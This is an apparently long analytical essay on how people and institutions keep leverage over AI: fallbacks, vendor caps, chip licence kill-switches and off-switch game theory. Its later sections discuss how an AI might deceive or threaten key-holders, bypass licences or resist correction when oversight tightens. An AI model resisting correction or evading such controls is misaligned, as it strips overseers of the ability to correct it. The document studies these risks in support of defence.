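Citizens had no part in the negotiation, though they had a stake in its outcome. Kulveit and colleagues expect surveillance and autonomous weapons to be among the technologies that reduce a state's need for public cooperation. A company's refusal to supply them is a weak safeguard if a rival will. If all the leading developers insisted on the same limits, they could control the government's access to these technologies, but a handful of executives would then have a veto over an elected government. Legislators could instead write such limits into law, which would bind every vendor and every agency.

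### Remedies for citizens

Shared ownership of AI is the most direct way to replace lost wages. Suppose wages make up 60 of an economy's 100 units of income. AI raises total income to 300, but wages fall to 30 and the other 270 goes to owners of capital. If citizens owned a ninth of that capital through a public fund, they would receive another 30 and have as much income as before. The economy could afford this, but a later government could cut the payments.

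Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Alaskans could at least vote and had other income. Such a fund would protect people better if they held its shares individually, with voting rights, than if officials decided the payment each year. The fund would also have to buy into new companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs even though it began with most of the wealth.

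Taxes on AI revenue could raise the same money without anyone buying shares. Kulveit and colleagues support progressive taxes of this kind and limits on what AI systems may own, but expect both to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule reduces profits, the more companies gain by evading it. A country that taxes heavily may also lose data centres to one that doesn't, though an international minimum rate would help. Taxation also leaves a government dependent on AI companies for its income, which *The Intelligence Curse* warns about.

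Publicly owned computing gives people an alternative supplier. In the component example, a public supplier with costs of 10 would bring the price down from 100 to about 10 even if it won few orders, because the private supplier would have to match it. But a public data centre still needs chips from the same few manufacturers, and the government that runs it can deny its critics access. An independent board with a legal duty to serve all users would reduce the risk of such denials.

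Open-weight models also add competition, which makes it hard for one developer to charge far more than the cost of running a model. No company or government can recall a copy that someone has already downloaded, even from people who misuse it. Users still need computing power to run these models, so some of the leverage passes from developers to the owners of data centres. Open-weight models also don't make institutions need people. A small firm that uses a free model to stop depending on its AI vendor may also use it to replace staff.

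Drago and Laine want developers to build technology that keeps people relevant. This would address that last problem as long as a person with AI produces more than AI alone and is hard to replace.

Coalitions could give people leverage by letting them withhold their work together. A union that includes everyone able to do a job turns many competing suppliers into one, as Samsung's chip workers came close to doing. But members are always tempted to undercut each other. Suppose a job costs 10 to do, and ten suppliers agree to charge 60 and share the profit, so each earns 5. A supplier that secretly offers to do the whole job for 55 earns 45. Unions and professions use contracts, strike funds and licensing laws to prevent this, but none of these helps against an AI outside the coalition. If the AI can do the work for 12, the members can't charge much more than 12, even if they all keep to their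 agreement.

States can also form coalitions, and some states control inputs that AI companies cannot yet replace. The Netherlands, for instance, has the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Together, such countries could demand reliable access to leading models in return for what they supply. Their governments would hold the leverage, and citizens would share in it only if they could still vote those governments out.

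## How can institutions keep a working alternative to AI?

Coalitions and public suppliers can lower what customers pay for AI, but a utility that cannot run its pumps without AI still has to buy it from someone. The utility can also reduce how much it would lose if it had to operate without AI.

In the earlier contract example, losing the AI control system cost the water utility 2 million a day for 90 days, or 180 million, while the vendor lost 5 million. Suppose the utility keeps a manual control room that can deliver 70 per cent of normal capacity. If its losses are proportional to the missing capacity, it loses 600,000 a day, or 54 million over 90 days. If a second vendor can also take over within 10 days, the utility's loss falls to 6 million, close to the vendor's 5 million.

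The table also shows the price rise under Nash's rule and how likely a serious fault must be before managers would halt the system. As before, a real fault would eventually cause 1 billion in damage.

| What the utility has | Loss from a break | Price rise at renewal | Managers halt above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 180 million | 87.5 million | 18% |
| Manual control room | 54 million | 24.5 million | 5.4% |
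| Second vendor | 20 million | 7.5 million | 2% |
| Both | 6 million | 0.5 million | 0.6% |

The real losses might not be proportional. A utility that can choose whom to cut off would cut off car washes and lawns first, and might lose much less than 30 per cent of the water's value. A utility that loses pressure across the whole network might lose more.

### Manual procedures and drills

In December 2015, attackers took over the control software of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment to manual and restored power within hours, as Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway describe in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The software was ordinary automation, but the same fallback would work if an AI system failed, as long as the crews still knew the manual controls.

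RAND recommends that operators keep that knowledge by writing, testing and updating detailed documentation, preparing a human-led procedure for every critical system they automate, and drilling enough people to carry it out. Mail & Guardian suggests starting from a "minimum decision capability", the smallest combination of people, information, communications and procedures that still allows safe decisions on essentials. For the water utility, this might be a handful of operators, pressure readings that bypass the AI vendor's software, radios, and a written list of districts in the order they should be supplied.

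The control room should then occasionally run with part of the AI unavailable, so that operators learn which decisions slow down and which operations they have to suspend. *Mail & Guardian* also describes a harder exercise, in which the AI keeps running but the organisers tell operators that its advice may be unreliable. This is closer to a real fault, because the screens still look normal and someone has to decide to stop relying on them.

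Aviation offers some evidence on which skills last. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks normally left to automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising instrument failures. If control rooms are similar, operators may remember how to open a valve longer than how to work out which valve to open. In that case, drills should include faults that operators have to diagnose.

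*Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), by Robert Anderson and colleagues, compared health workers who practised cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) at different intervals. After a year, 58 per cent of those who trained every month performed excellent CPR, compared with 26 per cent of those who trained every three months and 15 per cent of those who trained once a year. CPR is a short physical routine, so these intervals may not suit a waterworks, but the trial gives reason to doubt that one drill a year is enough.

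The pilots kept their physical skills with little practice, but many of the health workers did not. One plausible reason is that the pilots, like the operators Bainbridge described, had learned to do the job by hand before they relied on automation. If so, a utility would need many more drills once the last of its operators who had learned that way retired.

A day's drill at 70 per cent capacity also costs the utility 600,000 if demand is normal, so managers will prefer to hold drills in a wet week, when 70 per cent meets demand and the test is easiest.

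### A second provider that can take over

A second vendor can be ready in 10 days only if it has already connected its system to the pumps and tested it there. The safest arrangement is to run both systems all the time. Form3, a British payments company, says it does this with its cloud providers so that payments continue when one of them has trouble (The Paypers, *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*). Keeping the second system on standby costs less, but it can stop working unnoticed when the plant changes.

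The utility should also fix the second vendor's price in advance. Otherwise, once the first vendor has gone, the second could demand nearly as much as the first did, because the utility would be losing money every day.

Switching is faster if the utility keeps what a new model would need, such as prompts and operating history, outside the vendor's system. It can also put a layer of its own software between its other programs and the AI model, so that it can change the model without rewriting everything. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*, which summarises a Bank of England article on using AI for cyber defence, says that such layers can reduce early dependence on one model or vendor and a modular design makes substitution easier.

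Portability has limits, though. A prompt tuned to one model may work badly on another, so the utility needs to test both regularly on a set of past situations. The extra layer also takes effort to maintain, may prevent the utility from using features that only one model has, and can fail.

Two vendors may depend on the same supplier. The outages of September 2026 raised the suspicion that Claude and Grok do, but nobody has confirmed it. PwC Legal warns that "fourth party dependencies", meaning a firm's reliance on its suppliers' suppliers, can invalidate simple diversification. Even separate suppliers might not be enough. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a group of regulators and industry representatives noted that firms using different AI models can still fail together because of speed, autonomy and shared points of attack.

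Suppose one break in five disables both of the utility's vendors for the full 90 days. With the manual control room, the utility loses 54 million in those cases and 6 million in the others, an average of 15.6 million per break. Without it, the utility loses the whole 180 million whenever both vendors fail, which raises the average to 52 million.

### Removing authority in stages

Managers can remove an AI system's permissions in stages before switching it off. *Mail & Guardian* calls this "authority degradation". At the utility, the system might normally change pump settings by itself. If two pressure sensors disagree, it could only recommend changes. If the doubt grows, operators would see the sensor readings without the AI's interpretation, and finally switch to manual procedures.

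The advantage is that the early steps are cheap. If asking operators to approve each change costs 50,000 a day, doing it for 90 days costs 4.5 million, and managers would accept that cost at a 0.45 per cent chance of the 1 billion fault. They would not halt the whole system on so weak a suspicion, even with a manual control room. (This assumes that operators would catch the harmful changes.)

Staged removal needs a signal that something is wrong, but a faulty system may report high confidence, so independent sensors help. It also helps if managers write the rules beforehand, because during an incident they may hesitate to demote an expensive system that usually works. Members of the Bank of England's group suggested predefined circuit breakers for some high-risk uses. In a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, 42 per cent said their banks had no defined "kill switches" for models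 that cross preset limits, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). The software company SAS, which sells risk management tools to banks, co-sponsored the survey.

The plant also has to be able to run at each lower level. A utility that has cut its water reserves to suit fast automatic control would have to keep more water in its tanks to give people time to approve each change, and this spare capacity is part of the cost.

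*Mail & Guardian* adds that the system should not regain authority automatically when engineers repair the broken sensor. Operators should first check that the system works again, since its earlier errors may still affect schedules and forecasts.

### Why a firm drops a fallback that its customers need

Suppose the manual control room costs 4 million a year and a 90-day break has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any year. The control room would save the utility 126 million in a break, or about 3.8 million a year on average. That is less than the room costs, so a utility that counts only its own losses from outages would close it.

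But households, hospitals and factories also lose when the water stops. If the control room saves them twice as much as it saves the utility, it is worth about 11.3 million a year to the region, nearly three times its cost. The utility would keep it only if the yearly chance of a break were above 3.2 per cent, but it is worth its cost to the region at anything above 1.1 per cent. When the chance is between those two figures, markets provide too few fallbacks.

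The 3 per cent is invented and could easily be too high. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, and about 29 per cent of them began with a failure at an outside provider, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. That is about one such failure a year for every 19 firms. However, two-thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption, and a 90-day break must be far rarer. Even the suspension of Fable 5 lasted only 19 days. If the yearly chance were 0.5 per cent, the control room would be worth only 1.9 million a year to the region, and closing it would be reasonable. The case for expensive fallbacks therefore depends on how often long breaks happen, for example because of a ban, a bankruptcy or a fault that nobody can find, and there is very little experience on which to base an estimate.

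Over a five-year contract, the control room costs 20 million but reduces the price rise at renewal by 63 million. A utility that expects its vendor to bargain hard should keep the room for that reason alone, unless it can pass the higher price on to its customers.

But a second vendor gives the utility most of that advantage without any manual operators. With a second vendor that can be ready in 10 days, the control room reduces the price rise by only another 7 million and saves 14 million in a break, or about 0.4 million a year on average. That totals about 9 million over five years, less than half of what the control room costs. If the utility ignores the chance that both vendors fail together, its best commercial choice is to sign the second vendor and close the control room, which makes it much less dependent on either company but just as dependent on AI.

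A government can change this choice by paying for the control room, requiring it, or letting the utility add the cost to water bills. It could also make the utility compensate customers for their losses in an outage. In the example, customers would lose 360 million in a 90-day break without a fallback. A utility that could not pay that much might go bankrupt or get a government rescue, and owners who expect a rescue will not prepare for the full loss.

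Closing the control room is also much easier than reopening it. In a Carnegie study with recommendations for American federal and state governments, companies and other organisations, Pendleton and colleagues adapt established ways of reducing the risks of new technology. They argue that the boom in AI investment is strong enough to cover the cost of resilience measures, but that this opportunity will not last. They seem right about this for staff in particular, since a utility that still employs manual operators only has to keep them.

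### A reserve of critical workers

A region could keep a shared reserve of manual operators even if each utility employs too few. RAND proposes that governments organise such reserves, with funded training places, incentives for experienced workers to stay, and a pool of people who regularly renew their certificates and take part in drills. It compares them to the National Guard, whose part-time members train in peacetime. American states had no similar reserve when they called COBOL programmers out of retirement in 2020, and they were fortunate that enough were still available.

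Retired experts will not always be available, and documents may not replace them. RAND describes how nuclear scientists trying to restart production of some weapons materials could not reproduce an essential component from the 1970s and 1980s. Regaining that ability took substantial investment.

Every profession could claim to be indispensable, so RAND would start from a list of 55 national critical functions drawn up by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Officials would identify the jobs behind each function, such as grid dispatchers and water treatment operators. States and cities could start pilot programmes without waiting for the federal government. Predictions of automation can cause a shortage of trainees, and RAND expects long-term commitments to help by reassuring students that these jobs will still exist.

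A reserve works best for long interruptions, because reservists can relieve the staff on site but cannot replace them in the first hours. A reservist may also have trained on equipment that the utility has since replaced, or be needed at another job during the same emergency.

The size of the reserve depends on how many utilities could fail at once. Three crews might be plenty for ten utilities that fail at different times. But if all ten use the same AI vendor, a single fault could hit them all at once and leave seven without a crew.

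### Limits on one provider's share

A regulator could limit how much of a sector one AI vendor may serve. Suppose one vendor supplies all ten utilities in a region and has a serious failure in 3 per cent of years. In those years, all ten utilities fail together. If no vendor may supply more than four utilities, and three equally reliable vendors share the region, the chance that at least one vendor fails rises to about 9 per cent a year, but no single failure affects more than four utilities.

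On average, the same number of utilities fail each year under both arrangements. The cap helps because four failures at once are much easier to handle than ten. Neighbouring utilities can lend staff and water, and four reserve crews are enough.

The cap would force some utilities to use a system they consider worse, and smaller vendors might spend less on security and so fail more often. It would also achieve little if all three vendors built their products on the same AI model or rented the same data centre, so the regulator would have to measure concentration among vendors, AI models and data centres. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that, among British financial firms, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 per cent of reported provider relationships, compared with 54 per cent for the three largest suppliers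 of access to AI models.

Financial regulators in the EU and Britain monitor this kind of concentration but do not cap it. The European Banking Authority does limit outsourcing by requiring that banks not become "empty shells". Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* explains that the authority's guidelines of September 2026, which cover services other than information technology, keep this older requirement. A similar rule for AI could require a water utility to keep enough of its own staff and knowledge to remain a functioning company, whichever vendors it used.

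### What the law requires in late 2026

The most detailed rules on alternatives apply to finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to have documented and tested exit strategies for technology services that support critical functions, according to SureCloud. If a firm cannot quickly replace a provider, it must say so in its strategy and set out controls for the time it remains dependent. DORA also prescribes contract terms on continuity, termination and moving data, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. Such terms would have helped the customers who lost Fable 5 without any contractual remedy, although no contract can make a company supply what its government forbids.

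DORA also lets European supervisors oversee critical providers directly. In November 2025 they published their first list, which named 19 providers, as Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports. They considered how much damage a provider's failure would do, how important its customers are, how many firms rely on it and how easily those firms could replace it. The list includes large cloud companies but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In July 2026 the supervisors issued a statement on the risks of frontier AI, but it addressed financial firms and placed no new duties on AI developers.

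Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties. In July 2026 the Treasury announced the first four, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Regulators can require scenario tests, incident reports and self-assessments from them, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended in January that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, but none of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

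Oversight of a provider does not give its customers a fallback, and the British regulators stress that firms remain responsible for their own contingency planning (FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026)). In October the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said it expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, maintain fallback options and know whether they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

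The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, overrule them and bring them to a safe stop. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to as late as December 2027, and the European Parliament and member states backed a delay the following spring.

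The Act's oversight duties cover the ability to override an AI system, but they don't require a utility to keep supplying water after someone stops the system. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, does require water companies to plan for continuity.

An override can also become a formality. In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, who founded the US Digital Service, gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. The machine stopped so often with unexplained error messages that operators got used to pressing P to proceed. Software faults caused six overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, an operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly repeated the overdose. An operator who approves hundreds of harmless pump changes a day could develop the same habit.

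Sharma and Pursiainen outline four modes of oversight and suggest choosing between them based on the complexity of the task, the level of risk and the severity of the consequences. This could at least reserve human attention for the decisions that most need it.

### Measuring whether a fallback exists

Regulators can't enforce any of this unless they know how dependent an organisation is. RAND's European branch and the UK AI Security Institute are developing a framework to monitor how much an operator uses AI, what could make that use fragile, and how mature its safeguards are. They are gathering detailed evidence on energy and water, and are also analysing food and telecommunications.

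For the water utility, the first part might record what share of pump settings the AI changes without approval. The second would cover its single vendor and retired operators, and the third its drills and spare systems. The three parts need to be combined because a good fallback makes heavy use of AI much less dangerous, and even light use can be dangerous if nobody remembers the alternative.

Safeguards are probably the hardest to measure, since a plan can look mature without ever having worked. In the 2026 survey of British financial firms, many respondents called their cloud services highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans. For the most important AI systems from outside suppliers, 81 per cent relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The detailed results come from 105 firms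 and don't represent the whole sector, but these firms work under some of the strictest resilience rules.

A regulator could ask the water utility how much water it delivered without the AI in its latest drill, and how long it could have continued. Together, the answers would show roughly how much the utility would lose without the AI. The utility would have an incentive to choose an easy day for the drill, so the regulator should choose the date.

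## Can AI systems be made to keep needing people?

A fallback reduces what people lose when an AI system stops. People can also make the dependence more balanced by ensuring that AI systems or their owners would still lose a lot without people. In the water utility's contract, every extra million the vendor stood to lose would have lowered the price by half a million.

AI systems still need people for physical work and expertise, but that need will probably shrink. People could try to preserve some of it by controlling chips and power, by reserving certain jobs and approvals for humans, or by building AI systems that rely on people for information. Three tests help to judge how much leverage such a measure gives:

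- Can the AI get the input elsewhere? If so, withholding it achieves little.
- Who holds it? The leverage belongs to them, and other people may not benefit.
- Would withholding it hurt people more than the AI? If so, the AI may not believe the threat.

### Chips, data centres and electricity

An AI system's software is easy to copy, but every copy needs chips to run on. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues argued that this makes hardware a good place to govern AI. Large training runs need big buildings and a lot of electricity, so inspectors can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and regulators can count chips and the operations they perform. The paper is mainly about regulating AI developers, but an AI with its own goals would need the same hardware.

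| Input | Can the AI get it elsewhere? | Who holds it? | Who loses more if they withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New advanced chips | Not quickly, but old chips keep working | A few manufacturers and their governments | Probably the AI, since existing services continue |
| Space in data centres | Yes, if another operator or country will host it | Cloud companies and their governments | Depends on what else runs there |
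| Electricity | Yes, if the data centre has its own generators | Grid operators and power companies | Often people, if essential services rely on the AI |

Withholding new chips does little immediate harm to people, but it works slowly and gives buyers time to find a way round it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Chinese companies have rented computing power from foreign data centres that use Nvidia chips. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department said it would restrict chip shipments to several of the Southeast Asian countries that host these data centres. If ordinary companies can find such gaps, a very capable AI probably could too.

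### Chips that stop unless someone renews their licence

Export controls are much less effective once a chip has left the country, but a renewable licence would let someone keep control of the chip for as long as it runs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that stores an allowance for how much more work it can do. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the chip generates a random number and sends it, probably through its owner, to whoever authorises its use. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. The chip checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and stops when the allowance runs out. Because each request contains a new random number, the owner can't reuse an old licence.

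The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to hardware in an unknown place with no internet connection. This default would also help against an AI that tried to block such a signal, since people would only have to withhold the next licence. Petrie would build thousands of separate checks into each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand checks would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

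Companies already use some of the technology. The American think tank CNAS (2024) notes that hardware in iPhones blocks unauthorised apps and that Google remotely checks whether anyone has tampered with the chips in its data centres. But nobody has built the whole system. Sastry and colleagues (2024) called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed a simpler version that companies could deploy within a year, ideally by updating chips they had already sold. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 hardware controls in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and still classed off-switches and renewable licences as needing research and development.

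Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If the firms had started at the end of 2026, licensed chips would become common between 2032 and 2034. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist by 2031 and is more likely than not by 2036, so on that forecast licences might come too late.

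Policy in 2026 concentrates on finding chips rather than switching them off. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which already monitors more than 100,000 data centre chips. According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, the tool is a program on the customer's servers and cannot shut anything down.

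The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require chipmakers to track where advanced chips are. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, points out that the bill's text says it should not be read as requiring a "kill switch". Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which criticizes the bill, says it would still have officials assess whether further mechanisms, including kill switches, are needed.

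### What a licence could and couldn't achieve

Withholding a licence removes a share of the AI's output, so the threat stays effective as AI becomes more capable, unlike the fixed threat in Mohseni's model. In the earlier example, people had to be able to destroy a quarter of output. Licences on most of the world's chips would be enough for that, if people could withhold them and the AI could not bypass them.

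Chips without the check would weaken the scheme. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year and every new chip needs a licence. After four years, the older chips make up only about 6 per cent of the total. But if they all still work, they provide as much computing power as the whole world had when the scheme began, and better software could let them do more. An AI that ran its own chip factories could also make chips without the check. A licence can therefore preserve people's leverage only while people control how companies design and make chips.

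An AI might also steal the authoriser's keys or find a flaw in the cryptography, which would let it issue its own licences. Petrie suggests using several kinds of check in each chip, so that one flaw wouldn't be enough to unlock a chip. His design is meant to resist well-funded criminals and, more ambitiously, states. It is much less certain that it could resist an AI better at cryptography than its designers.

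Petrie leaves open who should authorise chips, but mentions domestic regulators and groups of countries as options. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would refuse to let one party hold so much power over them. Several governments could share the keys, but they would have to decide how many must agree before using them.

Suppose five governments hold one key each. In any year, each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to renew licences for selfish reasons, and a 10 per cent chance of giving in to an AI that deceives or threatens it. If renewal needs all five keys, the AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance of collecting them, but there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one government stops the chips. If one key is enough, these two chances are reversed. If any three keys are enough, both are slightly below 1 per cent. This assumes that the governments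 act independently, which allies might not do.

Withholding licences could also hurt people badly. Nvidia objects in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a kill switch would create a single point of failure and attract hackers, and points out that its processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as AI data centres. Nvidia has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may not want chips that another government can disable. A scheme could also exempt scanners and radar, because Petrie's proposal concerns AI accelerators. Even then, Petrie acknowledges that the accelerators would stop working permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys. He recommends backups in several places, and licences that last for days so that a network failure doesn't stop everything at once.

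AI accelerators also run services that people can't easily do without. Suppose an AI population refuses to accept a correction that would bring people 100 units of benefit. If stopping every chip would do people 300 units of harm, they would do better to give in, and the AI population can work this out. If people could stop only the chips that train new models, with 20 units of harm to themselves, the AI population could believe they would do it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for finer control for a similar reason, since a complete shutdown would disrupt other work on the same system and many threats don't require one. Working fallbacks for these services would also help by reducing the harm from stopping every chip.

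### Jobs and approvals reserved for people

People could also keep some jobs that machines are able to do. Hyundai's union is already asking for something similar, as it wants no robot in the factory without its agreement. Cotra noted that reserving jobs would delay AI self-sufficiency. The delay would be longest where replacing people requires equipment that takes years to build.

The cost of reserving a job for people is the difference between what machines and people would produce in it, so it grows as machines improve. Suppose a chipmaker sells each chip for 100 and spends 90 making it. If keeping human technicians adds 6 to the cost of each chip and its rivals automate, the chipmaker loses 60 per cent of its profit. If every chipmaker had to keep technicians, prices would probably rise and customers would pay most of the extra cost.

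Small differences in growth between countries compound. Suppose two countries start with equal computing power. One automates fully and grows its computing power by 40 per cent a year, while the other reserves jobs for people and grows its by 30 per cent. After five years, the second country has 31 per cent less computing power than the first. It also gains little leverage, because an AI or its owner can use the first country's factories instead. A country can more safely reserve jobs on its own if it controls a supply that others can't easily replace. The Netherlands could require human staff at its maker of advanced chip-printing machines without immediately losing customers, although higher prices would give others more reason to develop a substitute.

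Reserving a few major approvals for humans is much cheaper than reserving whole occupations. Suppose a training run costs 1 billion and takes 100 days. A panel of human reviewers that costs 5 million and adds five days would raise the cost by 0.5 per cent and the time by 5 per cent. A leading company might accept that even if its rivals didn't, unless it was in a very close race.

Human approval of a training run gives people leverage only if the run can't start without it. Ansari describes proposals in which chips would begin a large training run only after several parties had signed it cryptographically, like the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. He classes the idea as speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who would sign or what should happen if a signer doesn't respond. The signers would also need to understand what they were approving, or they could come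 to approve runs out of habit, as radiation therapy operators got used to pressing P to proceed.

Reserved jobs spread leverage more widely than keys or approvals do. An AI might bribe or threaten a panel of ten reviewers, but it would find it harder to do this to 100,000 technicians around the world. The technicians would also have a reason to defend the arrangement, because their wages depend on it. They would still lose most of their leverage if AI could guide any newcomer through the work. And if they walked out of the power plants, households would lose electricity along with the data centres.

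### Relying on people for information

AI systems might also need people because people know their own preferences. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants only what is good for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can take an action at once, bypassing its off-switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

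Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who knows whether the action is good allows it only when it is, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. So the robot gains 4 over acting at once by leaving the off-switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human the robot never loses by waiting, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

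The robot gains less from waiting for an answer as it becomes more certain. If the action is good with probability 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9, a gain of only 0.1. If the delay reduces the value by more than 0.1, the robot does better to act at once.

Human mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision in a fraction e of cases, whether the action is good or bad. With the original odds, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot waits only if e is below 0.4. When the robot is 99 per cent sure, e has to be below 0.01. In this example, the robot defers only to a human who is wrong less often than the robot would be. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch. But if AI systems come to judge what is good for people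 more accurately than people do, the same reasoning leads them to stop deferring to adults.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies makes it easier to correct but less useful. Companies that compete on usefulness would have a reason to choose the more confident robot.

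The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI helps a human delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

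| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0, where running unknown code loses 1 on average, and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff rises to 1.75. The best plan therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and the AI's only goal is to help.

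The AI could avoid this by telling the human which code it has. Garber and colleagues show that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. But a very capable AI may know far more than it can explain, and Garber and colleagues also show that allowing only limited communication can make an AI defer less. If the AI already knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer.

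The AI might also learn what people want without asking them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an AI with another source of information may disable its off switch, learn from that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of such a source as a separate condition for deference, alongside the AI's uncertainty and the human's rationality. People have left a vast written record of their preferences, and an AI that predicts their answers well has little reason to wait for those answers.

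Information about what people want has one advantage over chips and keys, which is that everyone holds some of it. But withholding it would not put pressure on a selfish AI, because an AI that doesn't care about people doesn't need to know what is good for them. The robot in the game is worse off without this information only because it wants to help the human, so any loss to the robot is also a loss to the human.

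Designers could instead try to make the AI value its off-switch directly, so that it would defer even if it learned nothing from the human. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of built-in goals is enough to make an AI accept correction in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. This approach would avoid many of the problems above, but it would depend on developers reliably giving AI systems those goals. People would also be relying on the AI's alignment instead of its need for them.

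### When correction costs the AI something

An AI with goals of its own may lose something when people correct it. Mohseni models this by assuming that people value being able to correct the AI as well as what they consume. Each unit of control that the AI leaves to people costs it

(1 − alignment) × correction rate × value of its goal

because a correction stops it from achieving that goal. The AI also gains

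alignment × weight people put on control

because it cares about people to some extent. It accepts correction only if the gain is at least as large as the cost, so its alignment must be at least

correction rate × goal value / (correction rate × goal value + weight on control)

With a goal value of 1 and a weight of 0.5 on control, the required alignment rises from 0.17 to 0.50 as the rate at which people correct the AI rises from 0.1 to 0.5. An AI with alignment of 0.3 would accept the lower rate but resist the higher one. Better oversight could therefore provoke resistance if alignment didn't improve as well. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a human who catches more of the robot's mistakes gives it more reason to defer, because the robot has no goal of its own to lose.

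The result assumes that the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and that no amount of consumption would make up for losing all control. Under those assumptions, it holds even if the AI's goals are easy to satisfy, and the degree of alignment required doesn't rise with the AI's capability. This partly answers Barnett's argument that AI systems which no longer need people have little reason to harm them. Such an AI might leave people's food and land alone but still want to remove their ability to override it.

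The correction rate also depends on how the AI behaves. If people corrected an AI at a rate of only 0.02 because it seldom went against their wishes, the required alignment would be about 0.04. An AI that often went against their wishes would lose much more from correction, so people might have to rely on a licence or another control that works without the AI's consent.

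## Can law and binding agreements replace lost leverage?

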